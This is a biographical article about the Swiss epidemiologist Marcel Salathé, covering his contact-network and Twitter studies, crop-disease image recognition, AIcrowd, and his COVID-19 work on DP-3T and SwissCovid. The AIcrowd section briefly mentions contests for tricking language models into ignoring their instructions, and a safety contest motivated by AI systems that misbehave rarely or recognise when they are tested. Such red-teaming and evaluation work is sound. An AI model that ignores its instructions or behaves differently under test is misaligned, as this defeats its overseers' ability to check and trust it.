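# Marcel Salathé: from digital epidemiology to co-directing EPFL's AI Center

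## Training in biology and the first digital studies of disease, 1995–2015

Marcel Salathé (born in Basel in 1975) is a Swiss biologist and a professor at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he co-directs the AI Center. He helped establish digital epidemiology, the study of disease using data from phones, sensors and the web. He advised the Swiss authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic and has since spoken publicly about the risks of AI.

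### Epidemiology and contact networks

Epidemiology is the study of how and why disease and health vary across populations. The spread of an infection that passes from person to person depends heavily on who meets whom. The simplest models assume that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. For more realism, epidemiologists use a contact network, a map of who was close enough to whom, and for how long, for an infection to pass. Each person is a point, and each contact is a line between two people. Real networks contain many triangles, because two people who have contact with the same person have probably met each other as well, as Salathé explained in a press release from the US National Science Foundation, *Human networking theory gives picture of infectious disease spread* (2010).

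The usual measure of how fast a disease spreads is the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Digital epidemiology has the same aims as traditional epidemiology but uses data from digital sources, such as social media, phones and wearable sensors. People generate much of this data for reasons unrelated to health.

### Basel, Zurich and the clustering of opinion

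Salathé studied biology at the University of Basel from 1995 to 2002. According to *Net, bugs and rock ’n’ roll* (Gaitzsch, 2016), a profile in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, he chose the subject by elimination, left to set up an online sales start-up, and later returned to his studies, working as a programmer throughout. He earned his first degree, a diploma in biology, at Basel and his doctorate in 2007 at ETH Zurich, the federal institute of technology, under the biologist Sebastian Bonhoeffer.

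Salathé's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Complexity on the Level of Genes, Individuals and Populations* (2007), was in population genetics and evolutionary biology. Its longest part is about why sexual reproduction persists. Sex carries a twofold cost because half the offspring are males that bear no young, so a mutant female that clones herself should take over. Salathé tested several explanations in theoretical models. He found that sexual selection was too weak to stop a clone from spreading, but that spatial structure together with the build-up of mutations could preserve sex. Parasites were another plausible cause. In other chapters, he studied how networks of interacting genes and proteins come to have similar structures, and whether genes with many functions evolve more slowly (he found a weak but significant correlation).

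The Red Queen hypothesis holds that hosts that reshuffle their genes through sex can have offspring that resist the parasites now adapted to the parents. In earlier theory, this mechanism usually worked against sex unless selection was strong. Salathé (2008), in *Rapid parasite adaptation drives selection for high recombination rates*, showed that it can favour reshuffling if parasites that fail to infect a host suffer a severe loss of fitness.

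Salathé and his supervisor, Bonhoeffer, applied this style of modelling to human disease in *The effect of opinion clustering on disease outbreaks* (2008). They started from growing evidence that people in rich countries go unvaccinated more because of their beliefs than because they lack access to vaccines. In their simulations, a simple process of opinion formation produced clusters of unvaccinated people, which made outbreaks far more likely.

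For example, suppose that each case infects 3 others when nobody is immune. If 67% of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects about one other person (3 × 0.33 = 0.99) and the disease dies out. But in a group that mixes only with itself and in which 50% are immune, each case infects 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 others, so ten cases become 15, then about 22, until the group runs short of people to infect. This outbreak can happen even if immunity in the whole town is above the threshold. If the group makes up 1,000 of the town's 10,000 people and 72% of the other 9,000 are immune, overall immunity is 69.8%.

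Real groups are less closed than that, which weakens the effect. Salathé and Bonhoeffer found that it was strongest when vaccination coverage was close to the threshold, and concluded that the usual estimates of the coverage needed to prevent outbreaks might be too low. Their evidence came only from simulations, so data were still needed to show whether people who agree about vaccines cluster, and how closely.

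### Measuring contacts with sensors

In 2008, after a further year in Bonhoeffer's group, Salathé won a Branco Weiss fellowship, a five-year award for young researchers, and joined the group of the population geneticist Marcus Feldman at Stanford University. Very few people had measured the kind of contact network his models needed, so he first tried a substitute with the Stanford anthropologist James Jones. In *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, Salathé and Jones (2010) used Facebook friendships at five US universities. They acknowledged that an online friendship does not by itself mean contact, and assumed that two friends were often physically close if they lived in the same dormitory or shared both a field of study and a class year.

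On 14 January 2010 he and his colleagues measured contacts directly by giving small wireless sensors, called motes, to the students, teachers and staff of an American high school. Each mote sent a signal every 20 seconds, and other motes within about 3 metres recorded it. *A high-resolution human contact network for infectious disease transmission* (Salathé, Kazandjieva and colleagues, 2010) reports usable data from 788 people, 94% of the school. The researchers joined unbroken runs of signals between the same two people into 762,868 interactions, which lasted about a minute on average. Adding up each pair's interactions gave 118,291 contacts, which averaged about six minutes. On average, each person came within about 3 metres of some 300 others that day.

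The team then simulated an influenza-like disease on this network. Every 20 seconds near an infectious person carried a 0.3% chance of infection, which approximates influenza's spread in an outbreak aboard an airliner. A contact lasting *w* such intervals transmitted the disease with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.003)^*w*. Because people who fall ill go home after a few hours, the team counted only a quarter of the contact time on the day symptoms began, and none after that. On that day, an average contact had about a 1.35% chance of transmitting the disease, and a one-hour contact about 13%.

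They ran 1,000 simulations with each of the 788 people as the first case. In 67.7% of the 788,000 runs, nobody else caught the disease. In the rest, the outbreak reached 3.87% of the school on average, and 46.19% in the worst run. The total time the first case had spent near others predicted the size of the outbreak very well (r² = 0.929, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of people met predicted it much less well (r² = 0.525), because so many meetings were too short to matter.

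Some of the findings weaken the argument for measuring networks in such detail. In theory, uneven numbers of contacts multiply R0 by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of those numbers divided by their mean. At the school CV² was 0.118, a correction of only about 12%, so the old assumption that everyone has a similar number of contacts may be realistic enough there. In tests of vaccination coverage from 5% to 20%, choosing people by their place in the network beat random choice only at the higher levels. Karanikas's plain-language summary for Penn State, *High school social contact network sheds light on disease transmission*, left out that condition.

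The simulated epidemics agreed well with absences at the school during the swine-flu wave of autumn 2009, although the published comparison shows only runs in which the first case infected more than one other person. The data covers only one day at one school, and the model allows no infection outside the school. Salathé and colleagues wrote that nobody could derive public health recommendations from the study alone. In a June 2010 preprint, Salathé, Kazandjieva and colleagues had called the data, to their knowledge, the first of its kind from a school. They dropped this claim in the published version and cited earlier sensor work by the physicist Ciro Cattuto and others.

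Sensors and questionnaires may also give different results in the same school. Smieszek, Barclay and colleagues, including Salathé, later used both at a US high school because no one had yet compared the two methods directly (*How should social mixing be measured*, 2014).

### Measuring opinion on Twitter

By the time the high-school paper came out in December 2010, Salathé had moved to Pennsylvania State University as an assistant professor at its Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics. There he returned to the question of whether opinions on vaccines cluster. He could test this during the swine-flu pandemic because a new vaccine became available in the autumn of 2009 and people discussed it on Twitter, where messages were public by default.

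Salathé and Khandelwal (2011), in *Assessing Vaccination Sentiments with Online Social Media*, collected 477,768 English-language tweets that contained words such as "vaccine" or "immunized", from late August 2009 to mid-January 2010. They also recorded who followed whom. They could not read so many messages, so they used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. To provide the examples, 64 Penn State students rated 47,143 tweets. They rated a tweet positive if its author seemed likely to get the vaccine, negative if the author seemed unlikely to, and otherwise neutral or irrelevant.

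The program combined two standard algorithms, one to identify positive and negative tweets and one for neutral and irrelevant ones. On a test set of 630 tweets, its ratings matched the students' majority rating 84.29% of the time, while the students who had rated the most tweets matched it 64% of the time on average. The program's rate for the whole collection is probably lower, because the researchers had removed some tweets on which the students were split. Of the 318,379 tweets about the swine-flu vaccine, about 80% were neutral, 35,884 were positive and 26,667 were negative.

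To check whether these numbers reflected behavior offline, Salathé and Khandelwal computed a sentiment score for each area by subtracting negative tweets from positive ones and dividing by all relevant tweets. They then compared the scores with official estimates of vaccination rates. The correlation was 0.78 across the ten regions used by the US health department and 0.52 across states. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation in vaccination rates associated with sentiment, about 61% for regions and 27% for states. Sentiment therefore tracked vaccination only roughly, and the stronger correlation rests on just ten regions. Salathé and Khandelwal also noted that other factors, such as vaccine supply, might have influenced the results.

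Opinions clustered modestly around individual users and much more strongly within communities. Among the 39,284 users with a clear leaning, on average 60% of the accounts a user followed shared that user's view, compared with 53% when opinions were shuffled at random. In the most negative community, 76% of users were against the vaccine, compared with 27% in the most positive one. It was unclear from the data whether people had chosen like-minded accounts or had come to agree with those they already followed.

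To estimate the consequences, Salathé and Khandelwal returned to the high-school network. They simulated vaccinating 62.4% of its members, to match the share of positive opinion on Twitter, and then swapped vaccinations between people until the clustering was as strong as it had been online. Outbreaks that infected more than 5% of the population became over ten times as likely as when the same number of vaccinations was spread at random. This holds only if clusters of opinion become clusters of unvaccinated people who meet in person. They had not measured whether this happens, but they cited several studies in which vaccine exemptions clustered by place and social group.

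### The 2012 paper and the name of the field

In July 2012 Salathé and ten co-authors published *Digital Epidemiology*, a short outlook article that treated such studies as parts of one field (Salathé, Bengtsson et al., 2012). They wrote that traditional epidemiology relies on data that public health agencies gather through staff in hospitals, doctors' offices and the field. Digital epidemiology instead uses data that often comes directly from individuals, through the traces they leave when they communicate and use electronic devices.

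"Digital Epidemiology", a 2012 paper Salathé co-wrote, suggested that search engines could give early warning of respiratory illness, that social networks could do the same for vaccine refusal, and that online news could reveal a pandemic weeks before traditional surveillance. Researchers had already used phone records to follow population movements almost in real time during the cholera outbreak in Haiti. The paper also proposed combining wearable sensors with symptom reports and genetic sequencing of viruses. These data could rule out droplet transmission between two people who had closely related infections but never came face to face while either had symptoms.

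They also cautioned that Twitter use in the United States differed by age, ethnic group and region. Researchers often could not obtain data, or could obtain it legally but not share it, and they had to clean it with partly subjective filters. People never meant some of the traces they leave online to be public. The authors still judged that the benefits would be substantial on balance, and wrote that mining web and phone data was already having an "immediate impact" on the work of health agencies worldwide.

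Later experience has supported the article's cautions. One success it cited was Google's method of estimating influenza from web searches, which the company ran as Google Flu Trends. The service missed the onset of the 2009 pandemic and overestimated cases by 140% in the 2012–13 season, according to Mesquita, Perfeito and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological methods in transition*. Their review also found few cases before 2020 of health officials widely adopting digital tools, often because validation or funding was lacking.

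The 2012 article can fairly be credited with helping to settle the name "digital epidemiology". Some accounts also credit it with introducing the term, but it is harder to establish whether anyone had used it before. The practice was older and had gone by other names. The health researcher Gunther Eysenbach had written of "infodemiology" since 2002, "e-epidemiology" was in print by 2007, and John Brownstein, later one of Salathé's co-authors, had published on "digital disease detection" in 2009. The 2012 article cites both Eysenbach and Brownstein and does not claim to have coined any term. *Ethical Challenges of Big Data in Public Health* (Vayena, Salathé and colleagues, 2015) treated digital epidemiology and digital disease detection as the same thing.

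When Gaitzsch asked him in 2016 whether he was a pioneer, Salathé called himself "somebody who started to work in this field early on". In the same profile, Andrew Read, a former colleague at Penn State, described him as one of the first to see Twitter as a source of health information, when many thought the idea was crazy.

Salathé gave his clearest definition of the field later, in *Digital epidemiology* (2018). He offered a broad version, epidemiology that uses digital data, and a narrow one that he preferred, epidemiology that uses data not generated mainly for that purpose. Eckmanns, Füller and Roberts attribute the narrow definition to him in *Digital epidemiology and global health security*. The Twitter study meets this definition, but the high-school study does not, since the researchers placed the sensors there themselves.

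The narrow definition also makes the field dependent on whoever owns the data. Salathé observed that Instagram had severely restricted access in June 2016 and that future access to Twitter data depended on the company. He suggested that health authorities build their own data streams, or ask people to donate the copies of their data that European law entitles them to. Publications in the field fell after the pandemic, and *Epidemiological methods in transition* lists restrictions on Twitter and Facebook data among the possible reasons. In 2009 two researchers could collect nearly every public tweet on a subject, along with the follower lists of the users who posted them, but a team repeating the study today would first need to reach an agreement with the platform.

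According to an author's note for The Conversation, Salathé spent part of his last years at Penn State on teaching, leading the development of an online course on epidemics in 2013 and writing a programming textbook, *Nature, in Code*, during a visiting post at Stanford in 2014. He was also involved in PlantVillage, a website that helps farmers identify crop diseases. In the summer of 2015, about seven years after he had moved to Stanford, he returned to Switzerland to set up a laboratory at EPFL.

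## The EPFL laboratory, online teaching and AIcrowd, from 2015

EPFL appointed Salathé associate professor in both the School of Life Sciences and the School of Computer and Communication Sciences. His Digital Epidemiology Lab started work in early autumn 2015 at Campus Biotech, a research site in Geneva about 60 kilometres from the main campus in Lausanne.

Salathé explained the lab's purpose that October in a short article for the Geneva Graduate Institute (2015). He expected more than five billion people to have a smartphone and internet access by 2020, including many whom doctors and clinics had never reached. Online data could also cover conditions that traditional surveillance misses, since it is mostly limited to notifiable diseases, which doctors must report by law. Besides the familiar problems of privacy and access, he saw a need for advanced computer science to handle the volume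 of data, and he therefore argued for doing the work at a technical university.

Some of the early work continued what he had done at Penn State. One project used Twitter to study the side effects of HIV treatment, according to Gaitzsch. Another began with photographs of leaves, and a third with photographs of food packaging.

### Diagnosing crop disease from photographs

Salathé had started PlantVillage at Penn State with David Hughes, a biologist there. Farmers posted pictures of sick plants on the site, and other users commented on them. A program that recognised diseases could save farmers from waiting for someone who knew the crop, so Hughes and Salathé began collecting tens of thousands of pictures of healthy and diseased leaves, and made them free for anyone to use.

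In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) tested what a computer could learn from this collection. Sharada Mohanty, a doctoral student in the Geneva lab, wrote the software. The team sorted 54,306 pictures of 14 crops and 26 diseases into 38 categories: 26 crop-disease pairs and 12 healthy crops. Five of the crops had only one category, so identifying the crop was enough to get the answer right. The PlantVillage photographers had picked the leaves and laid them on a black or grey sheet, according to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 review.

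The program was a neural network, a chain of simple mathematical functions arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the numbers that make up a picture, and each layer passes its results to the next. Here the last layer produced 38 scores, *z*₁ to *z*₃₈, one for each category. A formula called softmax then turned the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / (e^*z*₁ + … + e^*z*₃₈)

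With only two categories and scores of 3 and 1, softmax would give 0.88 and 0.12. The category with the highest value is the diagnosis. During training, the computer compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, so that the right category scores higher next time.

Mohanty and colleagues trained 60 versions. They used two existing network designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and started each either from scratch or from weights that others had trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. They used the leaf pictures in colour, in grey, and with the background cut out. Depending on the version, they trained on 20% to 80% of the pictures and tested on the rest.

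The best version, a GoogLeNet pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 80% of the colour pictures, classified both crop and disease correctly in 99.35% of the held-out pictures. The same design reached 98.21% when trained on only 20% of the colour pictures. The worst of the 60 versions reached 85.53%.

The team then tried pictures from the web and an online library of pest photographs. They checked the search results by eye and assembled two small sets of 121 and 119 images.

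| Test pictures | Correct answers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out PlantVillage pictures | 99.35% | 2.6% |
| 121 outside pictures | 31.40% | 2.6% |
| 119 outside pictures | 31.69% | 2.6% |
| First outside set, crop already known | 47.8% | 22.5% |
| Second outside set, crop already known | 54.5% | 31.4% |

The last two rows cover only crops with at least two categories. These tests are closer to real use, since farmers know what they have planted, but the program was still wrong about half the time. The results for the full sets of 121 and 119 pictures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the team reported whichever version did best on each set.

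The gap arises because the held-out pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. A high score on them shows that the network could recognise new leaves photographed in the same way, singly, facing up and on a plain background. It is weak evidence that the network could recognise disease in a leaf still on the plant, in shadow and partly behind another. Mohanty and colleagues made the grey and cut-out versions because they worried that the network might rely on the lighting or the background instead of the disease. Accuracy barely fell without the background, so the network did not need it, but this test could not rule out reliance on other peculiarities of the collection. A smaller problem was that the collection often contains several pictures of the same leaf, and the team had the records to keep such pictures together for only 41,112 of the images. Some of the other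 13,194 may have had near-copies on the opposite side of the split between training and test pictures.

Mohanty and colleagues reported the drop and thought that a larger and more varied set of pictures would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. They proposed the method as a supplement to laboratory tests, which they considered more reliable. Later work has partly followed their advice on data. *Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Techniques for Plant Disease and Pest Detection* (2025) lists farms and public online sources, as well as laboratories, among researchers' current sources of training pictures. The original PlantVillage pictures are also still used, although a high score on them alone does not show how well a system would work on a farm. *A review of deep learning architectures for plant disease detection*, also from 2025, describes a system that used a neural network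 to extract features from these pictures and an older type of algorithm to classify them.

### From crowdAI to AIcrowd

Mohanty and Salathé also looked for a way to put machine-learning problems to people outside the lab. They built their own platform, crowdAI, because, as Mohanty put it, "we weren't happy with the platforms that existed at the time". In November 2018 the team turned it into a company, AIcrowd, headquartered in Lausanne, with Mohanty and Salathé as co-founders. Mohanty told this history in *Frontiers partners with machine learning challenge platform AIcrowd* (2019), an announcement by the scientific publisher Frontiers.

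Organisations bring problems to AIcrowd, and its staff help restate them in a form that outsiders can work on, according to *AIcrowd SA*, an entry in startup.ch, a Swiss directory of young companies. AIcrowd then posts the data and rules online. Entrants submit solutions, which the platform scores and ranks on a public leaderboard, and the best win cash. In one contest, the aid organisation Humanity & Inclusion wanted up-to-date maps for disaster relief. Entrants received small square tiles of satellite imagery and had to train a program to mark every building on tiles it had not processed before.

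The best-known early contest was "Learning to Run", which Stanford University organised in 2017 with EPFL and the University of California, Berkeley. EPFL's *crowdAI* announced that Amazon and Nvidia had contributed more than $100,000. Entrants had to write a controller that moved a realistic computer model of the human body through an obstacle course as fast as possible. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. While promoting a new partnership, Mohanty, a founder of the platform, recalled that people had thought the problem too difficult, yet the participants "managed to crack it in a short amount of time".

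Under that partnership, Frontiers agreed to publish the best solutions from selected contests each year as peer-reviewed articles, free of charge. Salathé argued that publication would spread knowledge of how a solution worked and give entrants a permanent record of their achievement. He was to be one of the collection's three editors, so he would help select and edit papers from his own company's contests.

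AIcrowd was still running contests in 2026. Its *Our Team* page listed Mohanty as chief executive and Salathé as co-founder, with no management post. An undated page from the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, *AIcrowd*, put the platform's community at about 60,000 AI researchers. Most of the cash prizes AIcrowd listed for contests from 2023 to 2025 were between about $10,000 and $35,000, including prizes for teaching language models to play chess and for tricking them into ignoring their instructions.

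The largest prize on the 2026 list, at least $100,000, was for a contest that AIcrowd ran with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, AIcrowd described the task as predicting how strongly each unit in a neural network would respond on average to random inputs. Entrants received the network's weights and a fixed amount of computation.

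The obvious method is to run the network many times and average the results. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, each network in the second phase had 16 layers of 1,024 units, and the budget was about 2.2 trillion arithmetic operations. One run takes roughly 34 million operations (16 × 1,024² × 2), so the budget covers about 65,000 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take four times the budget. To do better, entrants had to work out the answer at least partly from the weights.

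The organisers held the contest for AI safety reasons. AIcrowd explained in its introduction that running a system many times may never reveal a problem if the system misbehaves only rarely or is capable enough to recognise a test. The contest was still some way from detecting such problems, because its networks had random weights and had not learned to do anything. Entrants had until 17 October 2026 to submit.

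### Recording what people eat

The lab's nutrition research began with the problem of measuring diet accurately. Researchers usually ask people what they ate, and people forget. Recording every meal in a diary is more accurate, but few participants do it for long. Scanning a package's barcode takes a second, but it helps only if a database lists what the package contains. The lab could find no such database for Switzerland that was open, sufficiently complete and easy for other software to use.

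*FoodRepo* (Lazzari, Jaquet and colleagues, 2018) describes the database that the lab built to fill this gap. Gianrocco Lazzari was another of Salathé's doctoral students, and Salathé was the senior author. The lab hired students to photograph every barcoded food in Migros, Coop and Lidl shops around Lausanne, and they took an average of 4.4 pictures per product. Text-recognition software made too many errors on wrinkled packets printed in several languages, so the lab paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to type out the labels or correct the software's output. The students and the lab's staff then checked every product by hand. They validated the first 20,000 products in a few months, although a caption in the paper gives about 14,000 for this first phase.

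They also used arithmetic to find typing errors. The protein (*p*), fat (*f*) and carbohydrate (*c*) in 100 grams of food cannot add up to more than 100 grams, and the energy in kilocalories should be close to 4*p* + 9*f* + 4*c*. For example, a hazelnut milk chocolate had 10 grams of protein, 40 of fat and 43 of carbohydrate. These add up to 93 grams, and the formula gives 40 + 360 + 172 = 572 kilocalories, close to the 577 on the label. Chewing gum and some sweets fell below the expected energy range even when the typing was correct, because they contain sugar substitutes with less energy than ordinary carbohydrate.

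Paying people to type labels was expensive, and shops constantly change their stock. The lab therefore planned to let the public add products through a phone app. The database would accept an entry once three users had submitted matching details, and staff would step in if seven submissions did not include three that matched. A Swiss consumer association was already using the data in an app that gave packaged foods a nutritional score.

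Lazzari and colleagues pointed out that FoodRepo copied any errors on the labels, and that earlier studies had found large differences between stated and actual nutrients. The database also does not record what people bought or ate. The researchers saw it as one part of future studies in which participants would log their meals while sensors tracked their blood sugar and physical activity, to find out why people respond differently to the same food.

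Home-cooked and canteen meals have no barcodes, so the lab turned again to image recognition. Campus Biotech's *Digital Epidemiology Lab* lists tracking personal nutrition on phones, through automated image recognition, among the group's main activities. Salathé also founded AI for Nutrition to bring together the apps, datasets and software for this work, according to Trends Festival's *Prof. Marcel Salathé*, a speaker biography. AIcrowd has hosted a Food Recognition Challenge. Much as with the leaves, the difficulty is that a program trained on one set of photographs has to work on whatever people photograph with their phones.

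### Teaching programming and data skills

Salathé taught himself to program in the late 1990s, when, he told Gaitzsch, everybody in the field was self-taught. His own teaching aimed to make that route easier for others. *Nature, in Code*, the textbook he had begun in the United States, came out around the time he set up the Geneva lab and connects biology with programming. He also led the development of an online course of the same name, which uses JavaScript. Le Bé (2016) reported in *Marcel Salathé*, a profile in the Swiss magazine L'Hebdo, that Salathé had founded an online teaching start-up before he returned to Switzerland. According to his Trends Festival biography, he was in the winter 2014 class of Y Combinator, a Californian programme for new companies.

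In 2016 Salathé founded the EPFL Extension School and became its academic director. The school offers online training in data science, web development and cybersecurity, and is open to everyone. Its courses teach digital skills for use in any occupation, unlike *Nature, in Code*, which taught programming through biology. He also started and, with others, organised the Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference in Lausanne on the uses of machine learning across many fields.

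He later gave up the directorship, which a more recent biography, RegHorizon's *Marcel Salathé*, mentions in the past tense. He has continued to combine the two subjects in his university teaching. According to EPFL's *Marcel Salathé*, students in his digital epidemiology course begin with the classical principles, move on to computer models of disease, and finish by building a prototype digital tool.

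## Advising Switzerland during COVID-19

On 26 February 2020, Salathé gave a class on the new coronavirus, and the next day EPFL published an article titled "We need to buy time for a vaccine against the coronavirus". In March, he and colleagues including the Bern epidemiologist Christian Althaus wrote in Swiss Medical Weekly about the importance of testing, contact tracing and isolation.

The Swiss media quoted Salathé more often than any other scientist during the first year of the pandemic. Avis d'experts, an archive of broadcast interviews with Swiss academics, includes his interviews on subjects from the arrival of a new variant in December 2020 to vaccine passports in March 2021.

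### The Task Force and NRP 78

The Swiss National COVID-19 Science Task Force was formed shortly after the Federal Council, the national government, declared a state of emergency in March 2020. It was the first body of its kind in the country (Pauletto, 2022, *The Swiss National COVID-19 Science Task Force*). The government normally takes scientific advice from commissions that include both scientists and other representatives.

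The Task Force published briefs and made recommendations, while the Federal Council and the cantons decided which measures to impose. Salathé led its expert group on digital epidemiology but never chaired the Task Force itself. Matthias Egger was its first head, and Martin Ackermann, a microbiologist, took over on 1 August 2020 under an adapted mandate, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss National COVID-19 Science Task Force* (2020).

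Salathé joined the Task Force in 2020 and was still a member that November. An early 2021 speaker biography, USENIX's *Marcel Salathé, EPFL*, describes him as a member who "led" the expert group. He left before the Task Force ended in 2022, probably in the first months of 2021. He left because of Switzerland's technical backlog and wanted to drive digitisation forward himself, according to an undated caption from the news agency Keystone-SDA. Biographies differ on whether he is still a member, mostly because some are out of date. Trends Festival's biography describes him as leading the expert group in the present tense, while RegHorizon's uses the past tense throughout. The authorities continued to take scientific advice after the Task Force ended, and in December 2022 they announced a new 14-member body under the ETH professor Tanja Stadler, according to Walder Wyss' *Covid-19* (2022), a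 law firm's news item.

In November 2020 Salathé also became president of the steering committee of NRP 78, the national research programme on COVID-19. This post, too, gave him no say over public health measures. The committee oversaw 28 research projects and advised them on applying their results, as the Swiss National Science Foundation explained in *Election of Steering Committee of NRP 78 "Covid-19"*. The foundation had already chosen the projects that summer, according to EPFL's *Marcel Salathé selected to lead national COVID-19 research program*.

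### How DP-3T works

Contact tracers ask infected people whom they have met and then warn those contacts. This takes time and trained staff, and infected people can't name strangers who sat near them on a train. In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) cited estimates that about half of all transmission happens in the two or three days before symptoms begin, so warnings have to arrive quickly to be useful. They proposed digital contact tracing as a supplement to the interviews. Their design, DP-3T, comes in three versions.

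1. Each phone creates a secret random number, called a seed, and replaces it every day using the rule *SK*ₜ = H(*SK*ₜ₋₁). Here *SK*ₜ is the seed for day *t*, and H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From the day's seed the phone computes a list of random-looking codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth, one at a time. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 codes a day.
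2. Phones nearby store each code they receive, with the signal strength and the date. They delete it after 14 days.
3. A user who tests positive receives permission from the health authority to upload the seed for the first day on which the user was contagious. The phone then starts afresh with a new random seed.
4. Every other phone regularly downloads the uploaded seeds, recomputes the codes and looks for them among those it has stored. If the matches add up to a long enough contact at close range, the phone warns its owner.

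Since H works in only one direction, anyone who has the seed for Tuesday can compute the codes for Wednesday but not for Monday.

In a central system, the infected user's phone would instead upload the codes it had received, and a server would work out whom to warn. In the lecture slides *Thoughts on Health & Privacy from COVID*, Salathé objected that such a server would reveal who had been in contact with the infected person. Over time, its operator could derive whole contact networks and use them for other purposes. A DP-3T server holds only the seeds of people who have tested positive, so anyone who seized it would learn nothing about who had met whom.

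In 2010, Salathé had gone to an American high school to measure contact networks with wireless sensors. Early versions of DP-3T included data sharing for research as a secondary purpose, but the team removed it in May 2020. Troncoso and colleagues argued against combining an untested technology with the search for new epidemiological insights at that time. The decision made the system hard to evaluate because nobody could count the warnings it sent.

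The white paper has 34 authors at institutions across Europe, including the physicist Ciro Cattuto, whose earlier sensor work Salathé had cited. Twelve are from EPFL, and Salathé is one of the few in the group with a background in epidemiology. EPFL professor Carmela Troncoso led the team, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss pull out of European contact tracing App project*.

Sources differ on Salathé's part in SwissCovid, the app that Switzerland built on this work. Swissinfo's *Top epidemiologist urges greater uptake of contact-tracing app* says he "led the development", while the Science Media Center's *Prof. Dr. Marcel Salathé* describes him, in German, as "substantially involved". The second description fits the division of labour better, because two federal offices developed the app with EPFL and ETH Zurich, and a Zurich company, Ubique, held the contract to write it. Salathé contributed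 to the design, argued for the app in public and helped to evaluate it.

### The split over central storage, and the Apple and Google system

DP-3T started on 1 April 2020 inside a larger project, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), which involved 130 organisations from eight countries. PEPP-PT was meant to supply technology that governments could use to build national apps (Meyer, 2020, *Controversy around privacy splits Europe's push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*). It first supported both centralised and decentralised designs, then appeared to back away from the decentralised one.

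On 17 April Salathé announced on Twitter that he was "personally disassociating" from PEPP-PT. He wrote that he still believed in its core ideas but that it was "not open enough" and "not transparent enough", according to The Register (2020), a technology news site. The excerpt it printed does not mention central storage. EPFL and ETH Zurich also withdrew and put their efforts into DP-3T. Busvine reported for Reuters that critics of PEPP-PT feared "mission creep", in which a government finds new uses for data it already holds. According to The Register, a letter from academics endorsed four decentralised projects, including DP-3T.

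Apple and Google had more influence on the outcome than the letter did. Their operating systems kept apps from using Bluetooth continuously in the background, so a tracing app could not work well without their help. On 10 April they had announced a joint system, Exposure Notification, which also does the matching on each phone. The *Joint Statement*, issued that month by a group of academics, said that some supporters of central databases were pressing the companies to open their systems further so that apps could capture more data. The companies gave apps access only to Exposure Notification, and many governments chose the decentralised approach.

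Salathé's biographies disagree on how much DP-3T contributed to Apple and Google's exposure notification system. According to his USENIX biography, the group's work "influenced" the system, but in his RegHorizon biography it "provided the foundation". The dates allow for influence, since the DP-3T team published its first version on 3 April and the companies announced their project a week later, on 10 April, according to Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.1*. But a handful of Apple employees started the project and developed it in less than a month, according to a report relayed in AppleInsider's *Apple-Google contact tracing project originated at Apple, developed 'within weeks'*. Covid Watch, a non-profit that worked with Stanford University, said that it too had held discussions with both companies before the announcement.

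Troncoso and colleagues called one of their three designs "very similar" to the Apple and Google system, but the early April versions of the white paper contained only the other two. The record therefore supports "influenced" but not "provided the foundation."

### What SwissCovid achieved

SwissCovid began as a pilot on 25 May 2020 and opened to the public on 25 June, after Parliament passed a legal basis for it. It was the first app from a government health authority to run on the Apple and Google system. A user who tested positive received a single-use code, the Covidcode, and typed it into the app to release the phone's keys. The app warned people who had spent at least 15 minutes within about 1.5 metres of an infected user.

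In *Early evidence of effectiveness of digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland*, Salathé, Althaus and colleagues (2020) studied the SwissCovid app from 23 July to 10 September 2020. By the end of this period, about 1.62 million apps were active each day, equal to 18.9% of the population. Of 12,456 people with confirmed infections, 1,645 entered a Covidcode, and the app's hotline received 1,695 calls from people who had been warned. Doctors recorded the reason for the test in 7,842 cases, and 41 of these were attributed to SwissCovid. After correcting for the missing forms, the researchers estimated the total at 65 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 77.

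To compare the app with ordinary contact tracing, they estimated how many infected contacts it found per user who entered a code, on the assumption that all of that user's contacts had the app:

ε = *n* / (*c* × μ)

Here *n* is the number of cases (65), *c* is the number of codes (1,645), and μ is the share of contacts who used the app. If μ is the national average weighted by daily cases, 16.7%, then ε is 65 / (1,645 × 0.167) = 0.24. Studies of traditional tracing had found values of 0.23 in Taiwan and 0.38 in South Korea.

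The result depends heavily on μ. App users may tend to mix with other app users, and in a study of infected people and their contacts in Zurich, 71% of the contacts had the app. Setting μ to 71% lowers ε to 0.06. Salathé and colleagues reported both values of ε as upper and lower estimates, but listed reasons why the true number might be higher. For instance, some people the app had warned may have given only their symptoms as the reason for the test.

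The actual yield was much smaller than 0.24, because most contacts did not have the app. It was about four infected contacts per 100 codes entered, and about 0.5% of all confirmed cases. If the 18.9% of people with an active app were spread evenly through the population, both people in a contact would have had one only 3.6% of the time (0.189²). Doubling the number of users would have quadrupled that share, which is why Salathé kept urging people to install the app. The health office had hoped for three million active users. By late December 2020, the number of users was stagnating, according to Avis d'experts' *SwissCovid* (2020).

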